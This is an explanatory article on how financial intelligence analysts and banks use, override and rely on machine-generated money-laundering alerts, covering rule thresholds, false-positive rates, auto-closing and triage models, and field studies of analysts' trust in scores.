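# How financial intelligence analysts use, override and rely on machine-generated alerts

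## What do financial intelligence analysts do, and where does software come in?

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. Banks in most countries must by law monitor their customers' payments for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing. When something looks suspicious, they must file a suspicious transaction report (STR), called a suspicious activity report (SAR) in the United States and Britain. The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit (national FIU), the state body that analyses such reports and passes intelligence to investigators. These duties go back to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that the G7 countries set up in 1989.

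Financial intelligence analysts work both at the banks that file reports and at the national financial intelligence units (FIUs) that receive them. Some banks also call their own specialist investigators a "financial intelligence unit", which can be confusing because the two jobs differ a good deal. A bank's analyst works for a private company, sees mainly that company's customers, and can at most recommend that the bank report a customer or end the relationship. An analyst in a national FIU receives reports from thousands of firms and can compare them.

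American firms filed 4.8 million STRs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American national FIU. The British FIU received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, of which the banking sector sent 725,382 through a new online portal, according to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report*.

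### From a cash deposit to a police file

In an invented example, a café owner pays €12,000 in cash into her business account through a deposit machine. Nobody at the bank looks at the payment. That night, or at the end of the week or month, the bank's payment systems send it to the monitoring software in a batch with other transactions. One of the software's rules, taken from an example in the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, raises an alert on any cash deposit above €10,000, including hers. A few newer firms check payments before the money moves, but most monitoring happens afterwards.

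By this point the software has already filtered out nearly everything else. A €9,000 deposit made the same day fell below this rule's threshold, and no analyst will see it unless another rule caught it. People chose that threshold, often with little evidence to guide them. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) drew on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and others. One specialist called setting such thresholds "a shot in the dark", and Redhead found that banks relied on old data and professional judgement, with little guidance from the authorities.

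The alert goes to a first-level analyst, often a new graduate in an offshore office. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using language models for this step, lists what comes with it: the rule that fired, the time window, what the bank knows about the customer, and any earlier alerts. According to the paper, the analyst can then close the alert as explainable, keep watching the customer, or escalate. Most of the labour goes into this first level, which a former analyst described to Redhead as "like drinking from a fire hose". A survey of mostly European operations by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2018) found that 67% of investigators did first reviews, 22% did more detailed ones and 7% worked on regulatory filings.

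Cafés take cash, so the alert would normally end there. But if the analyst finds six similar deposits in a month, each followed within a day by a transfer to a furniture importer abroad, the analyst passes the case up. A second-level analyst checks whether there are real grounds for concern and may ask the customer or another bank for an explanation. Third-level analysts are the most experienced, many of them from the police, the military or intelligence, and they have more data and more time. They recommend whether to report, and the bank's money laundering reporting officer files the STR. The Dutch Banking Association stresses that analysts in the Netherlands still take part meaningfully in every decision to file. But first-level analysts review only the customers the software flagged, and each later level reviews only the cases passed up to it.

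Banks dispute official estimates of how long this work takes. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which presents a drafting assistant for these reports, cites a FinCEN estimate of 25 to 315 minutes for the final stages of one STR. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that banks answered an earlier official estimate with their own survey, which found an average of 21.41 hours, ten times the agency's figure. The banks complained that the agency had left out the alert reviews and investigation that come before the form. Redhead found that legal deadlines also vary, from three days in Australia and Russia to 30 days in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

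At the national FIU, another analyst may see what the bank could not. HM Treasury's *Economic Crime Levy Report 2024-25* (2026) describes a real case similar to the café owner's. A firm reported a client who seemed to be depositing cash of unknown origin and moving it through several business and personal accounts. The UK's national FIU quickly sent the report to the police, who found linked accounts. Several other firms then reported the same network. The national FIU refused consent for most of the activity the firms had reported, and the police obtained orders freezing nearly £150,000.

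Few reports can get that much attention. According to the Treasury, the levy on regulated firms supports about 75 officers in the UK's national FIU and 22 investigators in regional police units. These are not all the staff, but the number is small compared with 866,616 reports. Some national FIUs, including Germany's and Italy's, use software to filter or rate incoming reports. The American system relies on searches. FinCEN produced about 540 analytical reports in fiscal 2025, while agencies with access to its database ran more than 63.9 million searches. An STR can therefore go unexamined until a detective searches for a name.

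This makes "police use" hard to count. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that the US tax service's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 involved a primary subject on whom a bank report existed, but only 11.7% of investigations began with such a report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues from this gap that the reports mostly help after somebody has noticed a crime by other means. The distinction between starting an investigation and helping with one is useful. The comparison in the title is less fair, because the 28.7 million include 21.5 million cash reports that banks must file whether or not they suspect anything, and the 275 is an estimate for one of the hundreds of agencies that use the database.

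### Rules, scores, anomalies and drafts

Most monitoring still runs on rules, which are if-then statements. Redhead groups the common rules by what they look for: heavy use of a banking service, odd patterns of deposits and withdrawals, odd patterns of transfers, and links to high-risk customers or places. Banks add thresholds to these rules and vary them by customer group, so €12,000 in cash may trigger an alert for a student but not for a supermarket. Anybody can read a rule and see why it triggered an alert. But a rule usually covers one kind of behaviour at a time, and a launderer who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it by splitting deposits.

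A statistical score combines many signs at once. Engineers train a model on past cases, each described by measurable features (cash per week, number of countries, age of the account) and a label, commonly whether the bank filed an STR. The model learns to estimate the probability that a new case with features x should be reported, which *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) writes as F(x) = P(y = 1 | x). The software raises an alert when F(x) reaches a threshold that the bank has chosen. A bank can use such a model as its main detector. It can also use one for triage, scoring the alerts that its rules have already raised so that it can order the queue or close the lowest-scoring alerts without review. In both uses, the model learns to reproduce past analysts' reporting decisions, including their mistakes.

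Anomaly detection does not use labels. The software looks for customers who differ from their peers or from their own past behaviour. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a Brazilian project that trained a neural network to compress the records of 819,990 export firms and then reconstruct them. The network reconstructed firms with common patterns almost exactly, and the researchers marked the 20 it reconstructed worst as high-risk. This approach can find schemes nobody has written a rule for, but an unusual firm may be doing nothing wrong. Jensen and Iosifidis also found that studies of this type often include little evaluation of the quality of the flagged cases.

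Language-model assistants are the newest of these tools, and they mostly help later in the process, with the analyst's reading and writing. They gather records, explain an alert in prose or draft the narrative part of an STR. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports one month of live use with three analysts, who liked the guidance on why an alert counted as high-risk. Fluent text can also contain kinds of error that a bare score cannot. The system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) used one template for two types of explanation, only one of which identified actual payments, so a draft meant for a regulator included the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers found and corrected the fault. A tired analyst might miss a subtler one by accepting the draft instead of searching for evidence, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

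### Why most alerts come to nothing

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are *reportable*, meaning that a careful and complete examination would turn them into STRs. The other 9,500 are false positives, so analysts who make no mistakes close 95% of the alerts. To explain that rate, we can also assume that the bank has a million customers, that each triggers at most one alert a month, and that another 125 customers deserve a report but trigger no alert.

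| | Deserves a report | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| No alert | 125 | 989,875 | 990,000 |
| Total | 625 | 999,375 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of alerts that are reportable, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of reportable customers whom the software flags, 500 out of 625, or 80%. The *base rate* is the share of all customers who are reportable, 625 in a million, or one in 1,600.

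The low base rate is the main reason so few alerts are correct. This bank's software wrongly flags only 9,500 of 999,375 blameless customers, a little under 1%, but those 9,500 far outnumber the 500 real finds. Halving the wrongful flags to 4,750 would raise precision only to about 9.5%. The phrase "false positive rate" also has two meanings, which differ here by a factor of a hundred. Bankers mean the share of alerts that come to nothing (95%), while statisticians mean the share of blameless customers who get flagged (0.95%).

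Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure in such conditions. An analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right 95% of the time but would miss every launderer. Jensen and Iosifidis strongly advise against using accuracy to judge this kind of software.

Alerts more often lead to a suspicious transaction report (STR) when a person has done some screening first. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of referrals from front-office staff end in an STR.

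### How firm is the "98%"?

Writers on this subject often state that 90 to 98% of alerts are false positives. The upper figure traces back to *Network analytics and the fight against money laundering*, a 2019 article by the consulting firm McKinsey, which puts false positive rates at "over 98 percent" in a single sentence. The article gives no data or method for this figure, which covers the ratings banks give customers as well as transaction monitoring. Jensen and Iosifidis repeat it for alerts alone, citing only the McKinsey article, and other papers can now cite their review for it.

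One of the few better sources is an EY survey that asked banks what became of their alerts. In retail banking 14% led to an STR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in the markets business. The survey was small; nearly all its percentages are multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests about nineteen responses. It also shows that the false positive rate depends on how it is defined. In retail banking, the rate could be the 86% of alerts that led to no report, some of which had been worth investigating, or the 75.7% that analysts dismissed at first review as not worth raising.

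The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* has the largest count. Nineteen American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 STRs, or roughly 4 for every 100 alerts. The institute represents banks and was arguing that the rules waste their effort, but there is no particular reason to doubt the totals. The ratio is approximate because one STR can draw on several alerts and some STRs start with a referral from staff. Redhead's interviewees most often said that 80 to 90% of alerts did not lead to an STR, though two had seen as many as 20 to 30% become STRs. Redhead also gathered estimates from EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey, and settled on about 70 to 95% for the share that did not.

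There is decent evidence that roughly 80 to 96% of alerts at a large bank that relies on rules lead to no report. The evidence does not support 98% as a general figure, though that would be too low for EY's wealth and markets businesses. All these counts and estimates date from 2020 or earlier, before many banks had started using newer models.

### Nobody knows the right answers

These figures count an alert that led to no STR as a false alarm and one that did as a success. Neither assumption is safe, partly because the law does not require a bank to establish that a crime took place. British firms must report "knowledge or suspicion", according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026). American banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, as GAO, Congress's audit office, explained in 2020. Redhead found that suspicion could be read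 narrowly or broadly, with some banks looking for conclusive evidence and others accepting a pattern consistent with crime. Two competent analysts can therefore disagree about the café owner without either having made an identifiable error.

The threshold for reporting can also change. Dutch banks currently report *unusual* activity and will switch to reporting *suspicious* activity in July 2027, when a new EU regulation applies. After that date, analysts might close an alert on a pattern of payments that they would previously have reported, and a model trained on the older files will have learned the older standard.

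The American Bankers Association complains that an American bank typically "hears nothing more" after it files an STR. Redhead found that national FIUs and police do not usually trace what they do with individual reports, so even they would struggle to say what became of one. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study that recorded follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of STRs led to one. This figure is a poor measure of how many reports were sound, because police may ignore a sound report when they are busy, or use it without telling the bank. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about 10% of STRs had immediate investigative value, a figure Redhead cites. It expected the rest to be used later, if at all.

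Some feedback is starting to appear. US tax investigators have a pilot project to tell banks more about their reports. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* links STRs to 36% of the value of assets that the authorities denied to criminals in the year ending 2023. This figure helps to show whether the reports are useful in bulk, but not whether an analyst was right about a particular customer. Even a perfect feedback system would offer little on closed alerts, because nobody passed them on for investigation. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases somebody chose to pursue.

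So banks use substitutes. The Dutch Banking Association lists several labels on which its members train models (an internal escalation, an STR, the bank's decision to drop the customer) and concedes that there is "no gold standard" among them. A label from a later stage in the process is not necessarily more accurate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, people mostly judge the quality of an STR by its clarity and completeness when the bank files it, before police have had a chance to use it. To look for missed cases, banks can experimentally lower a threshold and have analysts examine the additional alerts, but those analysts are still judging whether the activity looks suspicious.

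Such substitutes can reward the wrong behaviour. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes *defensive reporting* in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. This is when a bank files mainly so that no regulator can blame it for not having filed. Suppose the invented bank's analysts correctly report 400 of the 500 reportable alerts and add another 400 STRs out of caution. Now 8% of alerts end in an STR, so the software appears more precise than the true 5%, even though it has flagged no additional reportable cases. The next model will also be trained on 400 wrong labels. Software that makes STRs easier to draft could increase defensive reporting. Richards, a practitioner quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to bring "more SARs filed and not necessarily better".

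## How can the work be divided between software and analysts?

Once a model has scored the alerts, a bank can have the software close low-scoring ones, order the queue, send some cases to particular analysts, or check analysts' decisions. Many banks combine these arrangements, which differ in how much labour they save and which mistakes go unnoticed.

### Closing alerts unread

In auto-closing, the software closes every alert that a triage model scores below a threshold. Analysts get the rest in their usual queue, which is now shorter. The last human decision affecting a closed alert is the choice of threshold, which managers make in advance for thousands of customers.

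If the software closes a launderer's alert, the bank records a low score and no investigation, just as it would for an innocent customer. The bank's statistics also improve, because a larger share of the alerts that analysts read will lead to a suspicious transaction report (STR). Dutch banks therefore check closed alerts at random. A European bank described in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), which tried both auto-closing and prioritisation, gave these checks to a dedicated team.

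Auto-closing mostly replaces first-level analysts. According to *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024), a note from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's bank regulator, the software's preliminary assessment replaces several levels of manual first review. Some banks introduce auto-closing gradually. Banking Today's *GRC Corner* (2025) describes one that trained a model on a year of alerts and review outcomes, tested it for six months and adjusted it after feedback from users. The bank first used the scores to put the riskiest alerts at the front of the queue, and auto-closing is its long-term goal. This order is sensible because, while analysts still read every alert, the bank can count how many low-scoring ones they report. It loses that count once the software starts closing them.

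### When is an alert not worth reading?

Let p be the probability that an alert is reportable. If reviewers make no mistakes, closing the alert unread saves the cost of a review and loses, on average, p times the cost of a miss. The bank should therefore close it when

p × cost of a miss < cost of a review.

If a review costs €20 and missing a reportable alert costs €5,000, the threshold is 20 / 5,000, or 0.4%. Any alert with a lower chance of being reportable would be closed.

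Reviewers miss some reportable alerts. If they catch only 80%, a review prevents a loss of 0.8 × p × €5,000, and the threshold rises to 20 / 4,000, or 0.5%. Less reliable reviewers justify closing more alerts without review, because each review prevents less loss. But a model trained on past STRs estimates the chance that an analyst would report the alert, so its score already leaves out the cases analysts miss. The right threshold for that score is still 0.4%, because raising it to 0.5% would count the analysts' mistakes twice.

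Now suppose that the invented bank scores its 10,000 monthly alerts and sorts them into three bands.

| Score band | Alerts | Reportable | Share reportable | Cost of reading all | Cost of missing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% | €40,000 | €25,000 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 55 | 1.4% | €80,000 | €275,000 |
| Highest | 4,000 | 440 | 11% | €80,000 | €2,200,000 |

Closing the lowest 2,000 alerts saves a net €15,000 a month. Closing the lowest 6,000, which include 60 reportable alerts, would save €120,000 in labour but cost €300,000 in misses. Even closing all of the lowest 2,000 could be slightly too many, because the rule applies to each alert and the table shows only averages. If the top 200 alerts in that band included two of its five reportable alerts, 1% of those 200 would be reportable and analysts should read them.

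The Dutch Banking Association describes another way to set a threshold, which is to fix a target for recall, such as 95%. At the invented bank, that target would let the software close alerts until it had missed 25 reportable ones. To miss the last 20, it would have to close alerts well into the middle band. At least 20 in 4,000 of those additional alerts, or 0.5%, would be reportable, so under the cost rule analysts should read them. The association also says that a bank must decide how much missed suspicious behaviour it will tolerate, and that "no SAR left behind" is an unrealistic standard.

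The weak point of the cost rule is its assumption that a missed launderer costs €5,000. Nobody knows the real figure, and much of the harm falls on people other than the bank. If a miss costs €50,000, the threshold drops to 0.04%, and even the lowest band is worth reading. If it costs €1,000, the threshold rises to 2%, and the bank could close most of its alerts. A bank that counts only its expected fines and a government that counts the harm from crime could both apply the rule correctly and disagree about thousands of alerts a month.

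The cost of a review is easier to measure, and it is changing. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports a claim by FNBO, a bank in Omaha, that AI agents have halved the time it takes to research alerts for fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. If a similar time saving halved the invented bank's cost per review to €10, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and alerts in the lowest band would be worth reading again. Cheaper reviews are therefore a reason to auto-close fewer alerts, provided the faster reviews catch as much.

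The rule also needs scores that are accurate as probabilities, and a model can rank alerts well without producing accurate probabilities. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, which describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC, reports an average gap of about two percentage points between predicted and observed rates for scores of 0.8 and above. At lower scores, the developers had eight or fewer labelled cases in each group and left those groups out of their assessment. Any threshold for closing alerts automatically would be at these lower scores, where a bank has to distinguish a 0.3% probability from a 0.6% one.

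### What triage models have achieved

Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, give one of the fuller accounts of a triage model. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They used roughly a year of alerts from a real bank, covering about half a million transfers between 400,000 accounts. Fewer than 3% of these accounts were suspicious, meaning they took part in a transfer that ended up in an STR. The researchers trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, chose between them on the next 10% and tested on the most recent 30%.

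Their first model used about 100 measures of each account's own history, such as how the money sent in the past week compared with earlier weeks. When the researchers set it to remove 80% of the false alarms, it kept close to 80% of the suspicious accounts. They then treated the transfers as a network and added counts of the counterparties of each account and its neighbours, which increased the share of suspicious accounts kept by 11.6 percentage points. Another set of measures recorded how often and how quickly 50 random walks along the transfers from each account reached an account already known to be suspicious. Adding these instead increased the share by 13.4 points, and adding both sets increased it by 15.5.

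The study's main result was a model that cut false positives by 80% while keeping over 90% of true ones. Under the closing rule, the benefit is less clear than these figures suggest. At the invented bank, a model that kept exactly 90% would close 7,600 false alarms and 50 reportable alerts. That would save €153,000 in reviews, but missing the reportable alerts would cost €250,000. If only 3% of alerts were reportable, about the rate in the study, the same performance would roughly break even. Closing fewer alerts would do better in both cases.

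The test also replayed old alerts, so no analyst worked with the model, and a "true positive" was an account that earlier analysts had reported. The random walks were computed as if the bank knew each alert's outcome by the next day. Investigations take longer, so Eddin and colleagues also tried using a model's guesses for outcomes not yet known. With a seven-day delay, the gain from the walks fell from 13.4 points to 6.4. Adding the walks to simple counts of counterparties then brought no further improvement, and the researchers suggested dropping the walks.

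Another test from the same period showed a less favourable trade-off between workload and detection. According to the review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but detected only 80% of suspicious cases.

OCBC's newer system, which is in live use, looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on the proceeds of fraud. It replaces the old rules instead of filtering their alerts. Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and three analysts can investigate about 100 of them. Analysts confirmed 61% of 211 monthly alerts as mules under the old rules and 89% of 302 with the model, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month.

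OCBC passes cases to analysts only when the score is 0.8 or higher, because three people cannot read more. As a rule for closing the remaining cases, that threshold would make sense only if a review cost 80% as much as a missed money mule. In tests on past data, about one in five true mules scored below it. The actual share may well be higher, because the developers could test only on cases that somebody had reviewed.

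A model whose alerts are mostly correct can still miss most of the laundering, and an analyst who sees only the alerts would think it excellent. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) tested several models on artificial data in which about one transaction in a thousand was laundering. Their best single model, set so that about 90% of its alerts would be correct, raised 72 alerts in the test period, and 64 were correct. But the 1.43 million test transactions must have included roughly 1,400 laundering ones, so the model found only about one in twenty.

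Triage also cannot find anything the rules did not flag. The invented bank would still miss the 125 reportable customers who had no alert, however good its triage model was. This limit matters because supervisors expect AI to improve effectiveness as well as efficiency, according to HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). Many designs still run the rules first. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a model that runs in periodic batches after a bank's rules, with a person validating its alerts. The paper warns that aggressive automation could raise a bank's risk of fines, and notes that filing deadlines, which it puts at up to 60 days, leave time for human review.

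### Putting the queue in order

In prioritisation, the software uses the same scores to sort the alerts but doesn't close any. Analysts start at the top and make the final decision on every alert they reach. If the invented bank's analysts can read 4,000 alerts a month, the top 4,000 contain 440 reportable ones, compared with about 200 in a random 4,000.

The other 6,000 alerts, 60 of them reportable, stay in the queue. Next month's high-scoring alerts will go ahead of them, so analysts may never read them. In practice, this can amount to auto-closing without anyone having chosen a threshold. But a backlog is at least visible, so a manager can count the unread alerts, ask for more staff, or have somebody read a few of the lowest-scoring ones.

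If the bank shows analysts the score, they can use it as evidence. A high score on an alert that looks routine may persuade an analyst to open one more account statement. But the file then no longer shows what the analyst would have concluded without it. When the analyst agrees with the software, the record is the same whether the analyst checked the evidence independently or just accepted the score. This affects OCBC's 89%, since the analysts who confirmed the mules knew that the model had ranked them as high-risk and had read a machine-written explanation of why.

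A bank can instead use the score to order the queue and hide it from the analyst. Agreement between the analyst and the score then means more, because the analyst reached the answer separately. Analysts soon notice if the worst cases always come first, but shuffling each day's batch before handing it out would prevent this.

Analysts lose information when the score is hidden. In the café owner's case, the model might give a high score because other customers who paid the same furniture importer had been the subject of STRs. An analyst who saw neither the score nor the reasons for it might never look at the importer. The bank would then record an ordinary closure, and nobody would know that the analyst had missed something the software detected.

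### Sending alerts to the right analyst

Banks can also use scores to decide who reviews each alert. *Research on the Construction of a Human-Machine Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering System* (2025) describes a simple version with two thresholds. The software closes alerts that score below the lower threshold and sends those between the two to ordinary analysts. Experts get the alerts above the higher threshold, along with complicated cases such as chains of cross-border payments. The software also closes more alerts as the queue grows. The same café owner might therefore get a human review in a quiet week but not in a busy one, which a bank could find hard to defend.

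The person or software assigned to an alert makes the decision, and nobody else looks at that alert. The bank therefore does not find out whether another analyst would have decided differently.

*Learning to defer* is a form of routing in which a model learns from past decisions which cases to hand to which person. Older systems handed over cases where the software's confidence was low. That is wasteful if the analyst is no better at those cases, so learning to defer also estimates how likely each analyst is to be right. If analysts had unlimited time, the software would handle an alert itself when it was more likely to be right than every analyst, and would otherwise pass the alert to the analyst most likely to be right.

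Even an excellent analyst does not have time to review every alert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system for this problem in fraud review. One model estimates the probability that an alert is fraud. A second estimates the probability that a given analyst will decide a given alert correctly, and it needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which is all that most firms have. An assignment program then distributes a whole batch of alerts to get as many correct decisions as possible within each analyst's capacity.

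It helps to plan the whole batch of alerts together. Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two alerts. On the first, the software has a 90% chance of being right and the analyst has a 95% chance. On the second, the software has a 60% chance and the analyst has an 80% chance. The analyst should take the second alert, even though she is more likely to be right on the first, because her review raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points instead of five.

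Some mistakes are also more harmful than others. In the main version of the test, wrongly accepting a fraudster counted as about 17.5 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting an honest applicant, and the researchers gave the more harmful errors more weight in training. They used a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. The nine analysts were also artificial, and a formula gave each one a pattern of errors that depended on the application's details and on the score.

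At the lower of two alert rates, errors added up to 4.58 units per 100 alerts when the software decided everything, with one missed fraud counted as one unit. The total fell to 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random among the nine analysts and the software, to 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, and to 3.4 with the new system. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% across all the tests. The new system did significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms were given the least weight, it did no better than random assignment, and the model of the analysts was worse than chance at predicting who would be right.

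The method works in simulation, where a formula generates the analysts' errors. Applying it to money laundering is harder because the second model needs known outcomes. Fraud victims often supply these by complaining, but closed laundering alerts lack them. If a bank used senior analysts' opinions instead, the system would learn which analysts agree with their seniors rather than which are correct.

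Alves and colleagues warn that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analysts, whose error rates would then rise while weaker colleagues looked better. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

HKMA's 2024 note favours fewer hand-offs and describes banks that combine the separate alerts on a customer into one review, which a single investigator can carry out. In the café owner's case, the same person would see both the six deposits and the transfers abroad from the start.

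### Using the software as a second reader

The analyst can also decide first, without seeing a score, and the software then compares that decision with its own estimate. If the analyst closed an alert that the software rates as high-risk, the alert goes to a second analyst, who has the final say. Dutch banks already have experienced analysts re-examine samples of alerts for quality control, and a score could help them choose which ones.

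Re-reading closed alerts that scored highly saves no labour on the first reading, but it can be a good use of additional time. Suppose the invented bank's analysts read all the alerts and catch 80% of the reportable ones. In the highest band, they report 352 and wrongly close 88. If they report nothing else there, they close 3,648 alerts in that band, of which 2.4% are reportable. That is nearly ten times the rate in the lowest band, so a second look at one of these alerts is worth far more than a first look at a low-scoring one. Re-reading all 3,648 would cost about €73,000, which the bank would recover if the second readers caught one in six of the missed cases.

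When the analyst and the software make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the case stays closed. This will happen often if the bank trained the software on the same analysts' past decisions.

### When closures become training data

In most of these arrangements, analysts' decisions become training data for the next model. When an analyst closes an alert, the bank stores it as an example of innocent behaviour, and engineers include it when they retrain the model. The Dutch Banking Association recommends feeding analysts' outcomes back into the model, and suggests retraining about once a year even if performance has not slipped. This keeps the model up to date as customers and criminals change their habits, but analysts' mistakes can also affect which alerts the next model raises.

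Suppose that 1,000 of the invented bank's alerts each month concern cafés that pay foreign suppliers, and that six of them are reportable. At that rate of 0.6%, the alerts are worth reading if analysts catch the usual 80% of reportable cases. But this pattern is hard to spot, and analysts catch only three of the six. The recorded rate is therefore 0.3%, which the new model learns. Because this is below the 0.4% threshold, the software starts closing all such alerts before an analyst sees them. If the bank also stores these automatic closures as innocent examples, the recorded rate falls to zero.

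The closing rule does not prevent this. Under the rule, there was little point in paying analysts to read alerts they judged so badly. Better training might have raised them to 80%, at which point the reviews would have been worth their cost, but the bank has now lost the cases in which it could have seen the problem.

Past decisions can also become inputs to the score. OCBC's model uses the number of a customer's contacts who have been the subject of STRs, and Eddin and colleagues use random walks to find accounts already marked as suspicious. A mistaken report can therefore raise the scores of everyone who traded with that customer, and mistakenly closing an alert on a launderer makes the launderer's associates look safer.

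Bias can build up in the same way. The most influential measure in OCBC's model was the customer's age, and older customers scored higher. They may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules, as the developers suggest. But if analysts mostly review alerts about older customers, most of the mules they confirm will be older, and the next model trained on those cases will be more likely to flag older customers.

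Banks can weaken the feedback loop by not treating unread alerts as innocent and by having analysts read a random sample of closed alerts. Labels from outside the bank also help. OCBC counts a customer as a mule if the police have ordered the seizure of funds, whatever its own analysts thought. Its innocent examples are less reliable. Analysts had cleared only 496 customers, against 1,680 labelled as mules, so the developers added unlabelled customers and treated them as innocent. Any undetected mules among them trained the model to treat their behaviour as normal.

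## What have field studies in banks found about analysts and scores?

Few researchers have managed to study bank analysts at work with scores. Most of the field studies come from Britain and the Netherlands, and they rest more on interviews than on observation or counts. Analysts told the researchers that software changed how they treated alerts. At one bank, a high label made an investigator take an alert more seriously, while analysts at another were more willing to dismiss a case because software had raised it.

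### One model, two designs

The European bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* is the most useful case because it tried both auto-closing and prioritisation with the same model. Julie Gerlings, one of the two authors, worked with the bank's project team for two years. Between August 2020 and August 2021, Gerlings conducted 23 interviews with developers, model validators, risk staff, investigators and the people who plan the investigators' work. Gerlings also joined daily team meetings and drew on e-mails and chat messages. Co-author Ioanna Constantiou began working with the material only after Gerlings had collected it, to read it as an outsider.

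The bank checked its customers' payments against 70 to 100 rules. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, then scored alerts from 1 to 100, but only those from selected rules that were simpler than the rest. The study therefore offers little evidence on how analysts would treat a score on a difficult alert.

Under the first design, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut the analysts' workload by about 20%. A data scientist told Gerlings that the bank wanted the model to be "completely invisible to investigators", although the investigators had often said they would like to understand it better. They noticed only that they had fewer alerts and that the remaining ones were harder. One investigator liked the effect on staffing, because without the model the bank might have needed extra people for the first 10 to 12 days of the month and had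 no work for them afterwards. The same investigator worried most about having to reopen closed alerts that turned up later in a bigger case.

The second design showed analysts a low, medium or high label on each alert but closed none, so analysts made every decision themselves. The capacity planners who hand out the alerts, mostly former investigators, used the scores to send out the riskiest first so that the bank would file its STRs sooner. When one planner heard that an update might remove the score, the planner said, "No, it is important! Don't take it away."

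The investigators were less sure. One had never looked closely at the numbers but said "knowing about this scale absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought a low label might help some colleagues decide, but might also bias them towards closing the alert. A planner worried that analysts would waste time "scratching their heads" over a high score that nobody had explained. Another admitted not knowing what a low score meant.

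Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that "if the score is low, effort is low and vice versa." This claim is stronger than their evidence, since one investigator described being influenced and another speculated about colleagues. They did not measure effort. People are also poor judges of what influences them, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than these two investigators thought.

The paper doesn't report whether seeing the label changed how analysts handled alerts, though the bank probably had the data to find out. Under the first design, analysts reviewed alerts that the model had already scored, without seeing the scores. Under the second, they reviewed similar alerts with the label in view. The planners already tracked how many alerts each investigator closed and escalated. Comparing alerts with the same score under the two designs could have shown whether analysts closed more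 of the low-scoring ones, or closed them faster, once they could see the label.

Even a clear effect would not show that the label did harm. If the model ranks alerts well, it makes sense for an analyst to spend more time on the high-scoring ones. The label does harm when it leads her to close a low-labelled alert whose file contains evidence she would otherwise have noticed, and the interviews cannot distinguish between the two cases.

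### Trust, resentment and one alert in a thousand

Gerlings and Constantiou looked for algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. They found neither aversion nor a lack of trust among investigators or planners. They attribute this to the model removing false alarms and speeding up reporting without interfering with anyone's work. This explanation seems right, but it also makes the finding weak. Under the first design, investigators had no advice to reject because they never saw the alerts that the software closed. Under the second, they could ignore the label whenever they liked.

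A British bank had a much worse experience. *Fighting money laundering with technology* (Demetis, 2019) followed "Bank X", a retail bank with about ten analysts, over roughly two and a half years of EU-funded projects. The bank had bought a monitoring system with about 100 ready-made rules and switched on seven or eight of them. An analyst called what followed a "prolonged period of havoc". Analysts judged fewer than 0.1% of the alerts worth escalating. After two years of adjustments the share was 1.42%, and the bank was spending around £450,000 a year checking false alarms.

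The analysts became demoralised and, according to Demetis, more inclined to dismiss a case if it came from the software. They could compare these cases with referrals from branch staff, who saw how customers behaved at the counter. Analysts upheld 40 to 65% of the referrals from well-trained staff.

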